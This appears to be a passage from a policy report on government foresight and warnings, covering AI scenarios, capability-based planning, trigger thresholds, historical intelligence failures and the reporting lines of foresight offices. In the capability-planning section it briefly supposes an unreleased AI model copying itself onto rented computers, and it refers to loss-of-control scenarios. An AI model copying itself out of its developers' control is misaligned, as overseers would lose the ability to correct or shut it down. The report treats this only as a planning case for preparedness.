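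The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* gives a reasonable defence for leaving some risks out of the government's assessment. The assessment aims for a representative set, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share. For example, a hospital needs backup generators whether a storm or a hacker cuts the power. But plans of this kind fail when a new danger behaves differently from the one the planners had in mind.

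Influenza is the best-known example. Mengesha and colleagues write that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020, but that the response to COVID-19 was ineffective because preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms. This explanation relies heavily on one feature of the virus. Planners also underestimated how many people a coronavirus pandemic could kill. The peer who opened a debate on the committee's report in the House of Lords (2023) recalled officials saying that such a pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, COVID-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain.

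As Ikani's case showed, officials had also listed new infectious diseases, but with a lower impact score than influenza. The 2026 register instead covers a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% and an assumption that up to half the population could fall ill.

### Planning for several futures

Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the Lords committee that Britain was weakest at responses that don't depend on correctly guessing what would happen. Two ways of planning are meant to avoid the need to guess.

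The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for AI and deliberately gives no probabilities.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Limited use, little disruption, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As above | Wider use, considerable job losses, many harms hard to contain |
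| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | Labour markets adapt and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | As above | Widespread job losses, with most profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at nearly all mental tasks | Fast growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from AI that does not act as intended |

The office built the original scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes. Of the 32 possible combinations, 13 made sense, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty. The scenarios include no action by the British government, so that departments can test their policies against them. A team planning a retraining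 scheme, for example, might find that it works in Augmented Growth but fails in Transformation Economy.

Without probabilities, a team can't apply the cost-loss rule directly, but it can use the rule in reverse. If a measure would be worthwhile only in Take-Off and breaks even at a 5% probability, the team has to decide whether Take-Off is more than 5% likely. Officials who would never agree on a forecast may well agree on that. The scenarios may also mislead people who treat them as equally likely. Two of the five assume that progress slows, but the measured trends showed no slowdown by late 2026. The office says departments have used the scenarios widely, but this is weak evidence of influence, because a team can run a workshop and leave its policy unchanged.

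Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, which American defence and emergency planners already use. A capability here means something a government can do, such as cutting off an AI system's access to computing power. Planners imagine an event, for example an unreleased model copying itself onto rented computers today, and ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. They can answer these questions without knowing how likely the event is.

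Their method has three stages. First, they collect scenarios in four classes: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three conditions, such as whether anyone intended the outcome, to make the scenarios as different as possible. Second, they rate each capability against each scenario. They answer yes or no to whether it helps, whether a competent government could do it without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it, then score its effectiveness and its harm to others on three-point scales. Finally, they rank the capabilities under several decision rules, such as favouring those that help in many scenarios or those that matter in the worst ones.

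The results of such an exercise depend on which scenarios it includes. The United States derived its national list of emergency capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the list was skewed towards terrorism. Varying the conditions systematically makes the choices visible, but a different team would choose different conditions.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. The researchers rated these themselves, with at most two ratings per capability, and consider the results tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost every ranking rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, which put containing deployed AI systems first. For 12 of the 13 capabilities, lacking that one alone made the response fail in some loss-of-control scenarios, and the researchers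 judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13. If a fuller study found the same, ministers could start on coordination before settling their disagreements about AI's future.

A government still needs the warning, because the method doesn't compare costs or identify when to start spending. The British government has taken up part of the idea. In July 2025 it reported that it was working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot assessment of the country's ability to respond to a wider range of scenarios (UK Government, 2025).

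### Triggers, and arguments over whether they have been reached

When a forecast gives no date for acting, planners can use a trigger, which is a measurable threshold, agreed in advance, whose crossing starts a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect advanced AI to arrive late should reconsider if AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

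A trigger has to allow for the time the response takes. If the response needs time t and the measured quantity doubles every T, then

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(t/T)

Suppose ministers want new laws in place before AI can complete a year's work, about 2,000 hours, and the laws take two years to pass. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in those two years, so ministers should start when it reaches about 31 hours. The best models had already passed that by November 2026. With METR's slower long-run doubling time of 196.5 days, the horizon grows about 13-fold and ministers could wait until it reaches nearly four working weeks, so the choice of growth rate matters as much as the choice of danger level.

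People may also disagree about whether AI has reached the threshold. If progress continues at its November 2026 pace, the longest time horizon would reach two working weeks by about March 2027. Officials could then argue over whether that meets the test of projects lasting several weeks, since AI would have only an even chance of completing tasks of that length. The test based on AI research is even harder to judge, because the companies hold most of the evidence.

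Copple describes a group of American military planners who tried to define "unambiguous warning", meaning a sign that war was certainly coming. After more than 90 minutes they were further apart than when they began. Mengesha and colleagues see the same problem in climate negotiations, where uncertainty about where a dangerous threshold lies can block cooperation. AI developers have published thresholds for their own safety measures, but these differ between companies, and outsiders have no reliable way to check whether a model has crossed one.

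A clear trigger can also be the wrong one. Before the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence had an informal checklist of what Egypt would need before it attacked, which was long-range air power and enough Scud missiles. Analysts therefore watched the Egyptian air force, while Egypt planned a ground assault that did not depend on it. The checklist gave analysts a reason to discount the troops at the canal.

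Some of these disputes are avoidable. Whoever sets a trigger can name the test, the success rate and the person who decides whether AI has met it. They can use several indicators, so that one bad choice does less damage, and set a date for a review that will happen even if nobody has agreed that the threshold was crossed. The cost-loss rule suggests low thresholds for reviews and other inexpensive steps, where acting by mistake does little harm, and higher thresholds for expensive measures. Britain already has a version of this for emergencies. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government, has written a plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for when it should take over the response. Because AI is classed as a chronic risk, these plans would cover it only as part of some other emergency.

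## Why decision-makers disregard warnings they have received

On 27 November 1941 the Navy Department sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, "a war warning". The message named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo among the possible targets but not Hawaii. Five days later Kimmel's intelligence officer told him he had lost track of Japan's main aircraft carriers. Kimmel asked, half-jokingly, whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near the base. He sent no long-range patrols to the north, and the carriers attacked from there on 7 December.

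By the following spring, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii under Joseph Rochefort could read a small part of Japan's main naval code. *The Battle of Midway* (2025), on the website Station Hypo, describes how they reconstructed the Japanese grid map and concluded that the next target, "AF", was the American base at Midway. To check this, the Americans had Midway report by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. They soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, placed three carriers in ambush, and in June 1942 their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

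The Americans had some warning both times. Dahl, in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), compares failures with successes and finds that success depends on intelligence services obtaining precise, tactical-level intelligence and on decision-makers being willing to listen and act. He doubts that analysts mainly need more imagination or better ways to "connect the dots". In a talk summarised in START's *Dr. Erik Dahl speaks about intelligence failure*, he also questioned the common call for more long-range, big-picture intelligence. Proctor reviewed sixteen newer cases and found none that contradicted Dahl, though each case study was short and relied on public information.

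Receptivity can be used to explain almost any outcome, because it is easy to call a commander receptive once he has acted. Dahl is more specific and traces receptivity to two beliefs, that the threat is serious and that intelligence is useful. After Pearl Harbor, Nimitz had good reason to believe the threat was serious. *Pearl Harbor and Midway* (2016) gives more weight to individuals, and credits one man with earning Nimitz's trust in his analysis. Governments can give analysts and leaders time to build that trust without waiting for a disaster to make leaders attentive.

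### Trends without a date or a target

Dahl studied attacks, where precision means a place, a date or a suspect to arrest. A technology trend supplies none of these. Even a good forecast of how much power training runs will need doesn't identify the sites. The closest equivalent to tactical intelligence is a developer's application for a grid connection, which often arrives too late for the utility to build the power lines in time. Officials who needed Dahl's kind of precision before acting on a trend would nearly always be late.

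Decision-makers sometimes act without a specific warning. The American controls on AI chips in October 2022 were based on a general trend rather than on a particular Chinese system that was about to appear. Senior officials already saw China's technology as a threat, and the controls needed little public money, so a rough forecast was enough. One case proves little, but it suggests that decision-makers' willingness to believe a warning matters even more for trends than for attacks. If the warner can't date the event, they can at least give the deadline for the decision.

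### Warning as persuasion

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, reportedly told an official, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) studies what makes a warning convincing. It examines warnings about conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003–04, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and how three governments and three international organisations received them.

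In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, the book's theory chapter, they distinguish three claims that a warning can make: what will happen, why it matters to the recipient and what the recipient could do. They also treat success as a matter of degree. Officials may notice a warning without accepting it, or accept it and still put other business first. The closing chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, identifies six factors that best explain the results:

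- how hard the conflict was to predict
- how much the government had at stake in the country
- how capable and credible the warners inside government were
- whether a few credible outsiders, such as journalists or aid organisations, took up the cause
- how many other problems were competing for attention
- which policies the recipients already favoured

*(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, by Meyer and colleagues, re-examines the Rwandan genocide, the standard example of leaders who knew and did nothing. It finds that most of the documents earlier writers had cited as warnings contained no actual warning, and that the picture at the time was more ambiguous than those writers had claimed. In other cases, too, warnings were often vague or buried in routine reports.

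Warnings about Darfur fared better. Two senior officials, Andrew Natsios of the US aid agency and Mukesh Kapila of the United Nations, raised the alarm with some success, though their influence varied with the organisation they were addressing. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* attributes their success to persistence as well as credibility. They tried repeatedly, looked for other channels and accepted some risk to their careers, and Kapila eventually went on BBC radio.

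The same warning can also convince one government but not another. According to *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness*, EU members' reactions to warnings before the 2008 war in Georgia depended on their existing policies, how threatened they felt by Russia and whether they suspected the warner of national bias. Warnings a few months earlier about Abkhazia, another breakaway region of Georgia, had partly worked. In 2014 the few warnings about Ukraine came late, when officials were busy with other crises. *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014* adds that the EU's new diplomatic service was partly unable and partly unwilling to persuade the European Commission.

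Dahl and Meyer differ mainly over how much blame the recipient deserves. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer says the study challenges accounts that blame decision-makers' "lack of receptivity and political will". Their positions are easier to reconcile than this suggests. Dahl praised the book for showing how much clearer warnings look in hindsight. He thinks a warning works only if the recipient is receptive, and Meyer and colleagues think the warner can influence that receptivity.

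In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) describes the people who are most effective at warning. They have already earned the decision-maker's trust in person and have a good record of earlier warnings. They also know the decision-maker's agenda, share the same broad outlook and will take professional risks. One of the most successful warnings he found described the humanitarian suffering but also pointed out how it would affect evangelical Christian voters and the leader's electoral chances. Imperial College's COVID-19 model seems to have persuaded British ministers partly because it estimated deaths under each policy they were considering.

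These findings come from foreign conflicts, and four cases are few for weighing six factors, but they suggest why governments may disregard warnings about AI. Many of the people with the best information work for companies that stand to gain or lose from the government's response. Meyer notes that politicians learn to look for the interest behind an expert's claim, and that the warnings they hear usually come with a request for money. Ministers also listen more readily to people who share their outlook, which is a problem when the warning contradicts that outlook.

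Stephen Marrin, who studies intelligence analysis, argues that even a trusted analyst may change little in American foreign policy because policymakers make their own assessments, which duplicate the analyst's work. The analysis is redundant when it agrees with theirs, and when it doesn't, they usually prefer their own interpretation.

Marrin's argument may apply less to technology. A president who has negotiated with a foreign leader has a view of that leader, but few ministers have their own estimate of how fast compute is growing. Analysts could have more influence there if they reach ministers before they take a position. American officials had taken a position on Chinese AI well before DeepSeek's R1.

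### Who pays for acting early

A decision-maker can fully accept a warning and still not act on it, because the cost of acting falls on this year's budget, while the benefit may come under another government and go unnoticed.

Elections can give governments another reason to disregard warnings. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in future damage, and concluded that governments spend too little on it because voters don't reward it.

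Officials don't distribute such money at random, so the $15 figure depends on how well the study allowed for differences between counties. The explanation is also open to dispute, because the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed with a formal model that sensible voters could behave this way if they could not tell whether a preventive project was worthwhile. Relief is easier to judge because the damage is already there. Weller and Jamieson (2023) suggest in *Correcting Myopia* that support for preparedness may be weak because people don't know how well it works. If so, a government could gain some support by publishing what its preparations are expected to save. That estimate would be much less certain for AI than for floods, which have a long record.

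A former US Defense Intelligence Agency officer argues in The Cipher Brief that government decision-makers share analysts' fear of taking the blame alone for a false alarm. The same caution can therefore affect a warning twice, first when an analyst decides whether to issue it and again when a decision-maker decides whether to act on it.

The former officer also complains that often nobody is responsible for turning a warning into a decision, because the analyst's job ends with the briefing and the minister's starts only when there is a choice to make. His main example is Ukraine. The United States publicly predicted the attack before Russia invaded in February 2022, but governments imposed the heaviest sanctions and sent most of their lethal aid only afterwards. The company whose intelligence team he led moved its staff out in time. But a company can relocate employees cheaply and without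 asking anyone's permission, while sanctions hurt the countries that impose them and need allies' agreement.

Officials can also avoid a decision by ordering more research. The book *Warnings* raises the concern that governments treat further study as a response to a threat, according to a review from NDU Press (2017). Further study is sometimes the right response, as when a power station can wait another year. It becomes an evasion when nobody has said what finding would change the decision, or by when the study must produce it.

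### Iran in 2026

In February 2026 President Trump decided to join Israel in attacking Iran. According to press reports, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had told him that Iran's military would collapse quickly and that the regime might fall. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, reportedly called the regime-change scenario "farcical", and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, dismissed it in cruder terms. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reportedly set out the risks without recommending for or against war.

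*Missing Intelligence*, a commentary by the British defence think tank RUSI written during the ceasefire that followed, adds that the CIA had reportedly judged that hardliners from Iran's Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei. Later reports found the regime still in control. Analysts had also long expected Iran to threaten the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

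Trump used some of the intelligence he received. In the days before the attack, the CIA reportedly located Khamenei with "high fidelity", and that information determined the timing of the strike. The agency's forecast of what would follow his death seems to have had no effect. This fits Dahl's claim closely, because the location was precise and helped Trump do what he wanted, while the forecast was uncertain and weighed against it.

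A Just Security commentator uses the term "permission capture" for a failure in which analysts gave honest advice but the president preferred the people who made action sound easy. This differs from politicisation, the bending of analysis to fit what policymakers want to hear, because the analysis reportedly reached the president intact.

Much of this is disputed. Most of the record comes from leaks, and officials who opposed a war have reason to leak their objections once it goes badly. The CIA reportedly did not present any outcome as certain. A more forgiving interpretation is that Trump misjudged contested evidence. Just Security's commentator rejects this because most senior security officials had dismissed regime change outright. But Trump could have doubted that the regime would fall and still wanted to destroy its missiles, so the officials' view of regime change doesn't settle whether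 he ignored a warning against the war itself.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that Hormuz had caught the administration out: "We planned for it. We recognize it." RUSI's commentators argue that an administration expecting trouble in the strait would have made Iran's small attack boats a higher-priority target than its conventional warships and moved more air defences to the Gulf states beforehand. Comparing his assurance with the preparations is a useful test because it relies more on what a government did than on what officials later told reporters. It is not conclusive, since interceptors were scarce and other regions needed them too.

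### Good reasons to discount a warning

A minister hears many warnings and can act on only a few. Experts contradict one another, and some are lobbying. Meyer argues that when British ministers said during the pandemic that they were following expert advice, they hid that they had to choose between experts who disagreed. Choosing one warning means setting others aside, and some of those will turn out to be right.

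Past errors are also evidence of how far to trust a warning. A president who remembered that American agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002 could reasonably demand stronger evidence from them the next time. Meyer reports that many officials in Europe recalled accusations that Britain had overreacted to the 2009 swine flu, which proved much milder than expected. It was reasonable to consider that precedent, though it was a poor guide to COVID-19. Officials needed to ask how the new virus differed from the old one, and Meyer advises warners to explain such differences before anyone asks.

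Decision-makers sometimes disregard a warning because they have no good way to prevent what it predicts. In October 1990 an American National Intelligence Estimate predicted that Yugoslavia would stop functioning as a federal state within a year and probably break up within two. It also concluded that the United States and its allies could do little to hold the country together. The forecast of the break-up was right, but officials did almost nothing about it, because they were busy with Iraq's occupation of Kuwait and the estimate had given them little reason to act. They may well have been unable to prevent the break-up, but they could still have prepared for refugees or for the fighting that followed.

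A warning also shifts responsibility from the sender to the recipient. The University of Bath's *Do Warnings Work?* points out that people who receive warnings they never asked for may see them as a way to deflect blame. Officials who suspect this, sometimes correctly, will look at the sender's motive before the evidence.

A minister can also offer any of these reasons as an excuse. As with discounted trends, a record made at the time would help to distinguish real reasons from excuses, especially if it included what evidence would change the decision.

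### Remedies for the people who receive warnings

Governments could require a written response to warnings. In the United States, when the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the law requires the secretary to answer within 90 days and explain any refusal. Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to respond to an annual progress report from independent climate advisers. Governments can still reject the advice under both laws, but it is harder for them to ignore it silently.

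Crash investigators have an advantage over forecasters because the accident has already happened and nobody can dispute the danger. A department can always answer a forecast about AI by saying that it is monitoring the situation. A useful rule would make the department choose between acting, rejecting the warning and waiting. If it chose to wait, it would have to name the date or evidence that would end the wait. The rule should cover only a few explicit warnings a year. If it covered every report, officials would write standard replies, and analysts might issue more warnings to protect themselves.

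The Just Security commentator proposes something similar for war. Before American forces fight, or soon after, the intelligence agencies would give Congress a record of what they had assessed, how confident they were, where they disagreed and which assumptions lay behind the administration's plan. Congress could then compare later claims of success with that record. The commentator accepts that this would not stop a determined president, but it would reduce the reliance on leaks.

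Exercises address a different weakness. Officials often don't know how to act on a probability. The former intelligence officer in The Cipher Brief wants decision-makers to rehearse turning warnings into action, as emergency services rehearse their responses. But a rehearsal can reveal a problem without leading anyone to fix it, as happened in Britain. In October 2016 ministers and officials took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with the extreme demands of such an event and listed 22 detailed lessons. Most of the work on them was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. Each lesson from an exercise needs an owner and a deadline, just as a warning does.

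Governments usually investigate failures by asking what the analysts missed. Meyer argues that clearer warnings would also let the public hold leaders to account for rejecting trustworthy ones, and that it should be plain who is responsible for acting or not acting. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016, examined ministers' decisions as well as the intelligence, but took seven years. Such a review is quicker and fairer when decision-makers have already responded to the warnings in writing. Reviewers also need to check, as Meyer and colleagues did for Rwanda, that what people remember as warnings really were warnings.

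If governments hold reviews only after disasters, officials learn the consequences of ignoring a warning, but the reviews never clear anyone who acted on a false alarm. The former intelligence officer thinks this is the hardest thing to change, because senior leaders would have to defend subordinates who took sensible precautions against something that never came. Britain did review its response to swine flu, and Deirdre Hine, who led the review, concluded in 2010 that the response had been proportionate and effective. Ten years later, by Meyer's account, officials still remembered the accusation of overreacting.

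## Reporting lines: closeness to power against independence

Richard Betts doubted that procedural changes such as written replies, exercises and fairer reviews could prevent the next failure. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), he argued that evidence will always be ambiguous, judgement will always waver and reforms wither with time. He blamed the worst failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. If he is right, a government that responds to a failure by reorganising is mostly addressing the wrong problem.

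Betts's notes on the 1973 war contain the best illustration. After the war, Israeli reformers proposed a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry, more freedom for civilian intelligence and a central office to evaluate everything. Betts showed that the United States had, or had recently had, an equivalent of each, and the attack had surprised it too.

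Remedies can also work against each other. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers concentrated on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis. In October 1973, officials had made the opposite mistake, disregarding warning signs because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule telling leaders to trust finished analysis would have helped in 1974 but done harm in 1973.

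Betts also doubted the value of setting advocates against one another in front of the decision-maker. Leaders who are not experts struggle to judge between experts who disagree, and giving every side equal resources strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones. Leaders also lack the time. During a brief spell as a junior member of the National Security Council's staff, Betts himself never managed to read all the analysis relevant to his work. According to a CIA review of his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he had similar doubts about the "fusion" centres that a presidential commission recommended in 2005 after the failure over Iraq's weapons. Such centres bring analysts together, but they reduce competition between agencies and become large bureaucracies that themselves block information.

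This limits what any new office can promise, but the office's position still matters, and may matter even more. If failures lie mostly with leaders, much depends on who can reach a leader before he has made up his mind.

### Kent and Kendall

A government that sets up a foresight unit, an office that describes what may happen and what it would mean for policy, has to choose the unit's reporting line, meaning who it answers to and who receives its work. Americans have argued about this choice since 1949, when Sherman Kent published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* and the political scientist Willmoore Kendall attacked it in a review.

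Kent thought analysts should stand behind the people who act, "with the book opened at the right page", as Griffin quotes him in *Estimating the estimators*. They should point out stubborn facts that officials neglect and compare options when asked, without choosing one. He wanted analysts near enough to policy to know what officials needed and far enough away to keep their judgement. Although people remember him as the advocate of distance, he thought too much distance was the greater danger. He said analysts who withdrew to protect their objectivity and ended up with no role suffered from the "sickness of irresponsibility".

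Kendall complained that Kent's analysts treated the future as if it were already settled and they only had to describe it. A president wants to change the future, so a forecast that leaves out what the United States might do is of little use to him. Kendall wanted analysts to work directly for the politicians responsible for decisions and to show those politicians which forces they could influence.

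His objection applies well to technology. The American satellite announcement of 1955 sped up the Soviet programme, and any forecast of Chinese AI depends partly on American chip controls. Analysts who aren't allowed to discuss their own government's choices can't forecast either properly.

Paul Wolfowitz made a similar complaint in 1995. He often thought he could form as informed an opinion as anyone in the intelligence agencies, and he suspected that analysts used their independence to hide ignorance or bias. This is a fair argument for keeping analysts close to policymakers, but his later career shows the risk. By 2003 he was deputy defence secretary and a leading advocate of invading Iraq. Griffin thinks the tension Wolfowitz described is real, but also that policy won out over analytical independence at the Pentagon in those years, with unhappy results.

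### Why leaders bend analysis

In *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, Rovner (2008) found that the main cause of politicisation was something other than closeness to power. He began by asking why a leader who dislikes an estimate would risk a scandal by pressing the agencies to change it when he could ignore it.

Rovner's answer is domestic politics. A leader who has publicly committed to a controversial policy needs to win over doubters. Secret intelligence is unusually persuasive because the public assumes the agencies know things nobody else does. The leader therefore has reason to want the agencies' public support, and no longer just their silence.

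He tested this on three pairs of cases. Lyndon Johnson's administration first ignored the intelligence on Vietnam and later politicised it. The Nixon and Ford administrations differed in many ways, but both politicised estimates of Soviet strategic forces. The last pair was the American and British governments before the invasion of Iraq. He found that leaders' political commitments strongly affected whether they politicised intelligence, while explanations based on organisation or individuals were "less satisfying".

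Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee sits in the Cabinet Office, alongside the officials who coordinate policy, whereas the CIA is a separate agency, but the two governments got similar results on Iraq. In an essay for FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank, Rovner writes that American estimates had never put Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile above 100 tons. In October 2002 the upper estimate rose to 500 tons, although no new information had arrived. The analysts had taken the number from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. In London, a member of the prime minister's communications staff suggested publishing the government's dossier in the committee's name because that "makes it more interesting to the media".

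Publication made the errors harder to correct. When United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq and found no sign of a revived weapons programme, neither country's agencies seriously reconsidered, because that would have meant publicly admitting they had been wrong.

Closeness still played a part. American officials repeatedly asked analysts the same questions, which led some analysts to conclude that the officials wanted a particular answer, and that kind of pressure needs regular contact. But policymakers also had contact with analysts before the summer of 2002, and in that earlier period they tolerated or ignored those who disagreed. Rovner's few cases all concern military threats and come from two countries, so they can't settle the matter. They do suggest that a foresight unit is most at risk once ministers need its forecasts to sell a policy, wherever the unit sits.

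### Seven bodies compared

Real offices have tried most of the possible positions.

| Body | Reported to | What it could see | Clearest effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUD Committee, Britain, 1940–41 | Ministry of Aircraft Production | Secret physics research | Serious work on an atomic bomb in Britain and America | Its work passed to a larger project |
| Technological Capabilities Panel, US, 1954–55 | President Eisenhower | Secrets of the armed services and the CIA | The U-2 spy plane and priority for missiles | Dispersed after reporting |
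| Office of Technology Assessment, US, 1972–95 | A board of both parties in Congress | Mostly open research | Evidence for laws and hearings | Congress stopped its funding |
| Office of Net Assessment, US, from 1973 | Secretary of defence | Classified data on American and foreign forces | Ideas about future warfare | Closed in 2025, reportedly restored in reduced form |
| Strategic Futures Group, US, to 2025 | National Intelligence Council | Intelligence and outside experts | The public *Global Trends* reports | Abolished |
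| Centre for Strategic Futures, Singapore, from 2009 | Prime Minister's Office | Work across the ministries | Training and shared scenarios | Still operating |
| Committee for the Future, Finland, from 1993 | Parliament | Mostly open evidence | A regular government report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |

The last two columns hide most of the difficulty, because it is much easier to establish when an office closed than what it changed.

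### Two temporary bodies that changed policy

In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. The British government formed a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee concluded that a bomb containing about 25 pounds of it would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943. Churchill approved a British project within weeks.

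In Washington the committee's papers went to Lyman Briggs, the government physicist who chaired the American committee on uranium. When the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant flew over in August to find out why nobody had responded, he discovered that Briggs had locked the papers in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Oliphant then visited the leading American physicists.

The British findings also reached Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research office and reported directly to Roosevelt. He saw a draft in July and received the official report in early October. On 9 October he took the case to the president, who told him to speed up the research and find out what a bomb would cost. American reviews that spring and summer had been lukewarm, so the British findings gave Bush the confidence he had lacked.

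The warning was delayed because it wasn't passed on, and one man caused much of that delay. Popular accounts tend to favour Oliphant's part in ending it, which makes a better story than Bush's. But Bush already knew the substance of the warning, so the locked safe may have delayed it by weeks rather than years. Bush's reporting line did at least as much to get the warning through as Oliphant's persistence.

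Thirteen years later, in March 1954, Eisenhower asked for a warning himself. He was worried about a surprise nuclear attack and put the problem to a group of scientific advisers. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assembled a panel of about forty scientists, engineers and other specialists. The panel had access to military and intelligence secrets and reported in February 1955.

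The panel had one of its biggest effects before it wrote its report. Lockheed had designed a light aircraft, later called the U-2, that could photograph the Soviet Union from too high for Soviet fighters to reach, but the Air Force had turned it down. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, led the panel's work on intelligence. He and Killian took the idea to Eisenhower, who approved it in November 1954. The U-2 first flew over Soviet territory in July 1956, and its photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than the Air Force had believed. The panel also urged the government to give long-range missiles the highest priority, and Eisenhower did so in September 1955.

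The panel had advantages that few foresight units have. The president had asked the question, wanted an answer and could order the aircraft himself. Its members had other careers to return to, so they had little reason to protect an office or please a minister. Its foresight still had limits. It recommended launching a small scientific satellite, partly to establish a right to fly over other countries in space, but that did not prepare the administration for the public's reaction to Sputnik.

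After Sputnik, Eisenhower made Killian his full-time science adviser and brought the scientific advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Richard Nixon abolished the committee in 1973, after some of its members had publicly opposed his plans for a supersonic airliner and missile defences.

### An office that belonged to Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 so that it would not have to rely on the administration for technical advice. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. Congressional committees requested studies, outside experts reviewed them, and the reports set out options without recommending one. OTA produced about 750 reports and other documents.

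Some OTA reports had a traceable effect. A 1983 review found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Other reports met opposition. In a 1984 background paper, the physicist Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, judged that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too remote a prospect to guide policy. President Reagan had proposed something close to that a year earlier. The Pentagon officials in charge of the missile defence programme asked OTA to withdraw the paper, and OTA refused.

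The Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, promising to cut spending, and they started with Congress's own budget. OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of that budget. Critics said its studies took too long to help with bills and duplicated work available elsewhere. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to save it, but it closed in September 1995. Congress has never repealed the law that created it.

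OTA's independence protected its reports from presidents but didn't help the office when control of Congress changed. Until then, Democrats had controlled the House for all of OTA's existence, so the committee chairmen who knew its work best were mostly Democrats. Its board, split evenly between the parties, could defend the fairness of any one study but couldn't convince new members that they needed more studies. The complaint that OTA was slow also had merit, since a study that takes a year or two will often miss the vote.

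### Closures by memo in 2025

The Office of Net Assessment was closer to power than OTA and far more private. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, traces it to a 1973 agreement between Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger. The office was to give the secretary independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including trends and likely problems. Its first director, Andrew Marshall, stayed until January 2015, under eight presidents.

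Its best-known work on technology was a 1992 assessment by Andrew Krepinevich, one of Marshall's staff, of how precise weapons, sensors and computer networks would change warfare. Soviet officers had written about the same trend years earlier. The argument became widespread in the Pentagon during the 1990s, and Donald Rumsfeld asked Marshall to lead a review of strategy in 2001. The office's effect on particular weapons or budgets is much harder to identify. *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that some of the office's products went to only one or two readers. That allowed frankness but left outsiders unable to judge the quality of the work.

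On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, closed the office by memo. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, judged the decision at least partly political, citing a Pentagon post on social media that accused the office of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". The office had also faced an older complaint about its usefulness. Lubin (2025), in *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*, reports that Marshall's successor had come in to turn it towards nearer threats.

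The office's present status is unclear. A Pentagon spokesman suggested at the time that it would reopen after a restructuring. The reference article *Office of Net Assessment* cites a Washington Post report of 24 October 2025 that Hegseth had restored it in a downgraded form, and adds that its budget is smaller. But the official list of senior posts that the Department of Defense (2026) issued on 5 August 2026 still shows the office and the director's position as abolished. Both can be true if the office came back without a director who advises the secretary directly, in which case it has lost the reporting line that distinguished it.

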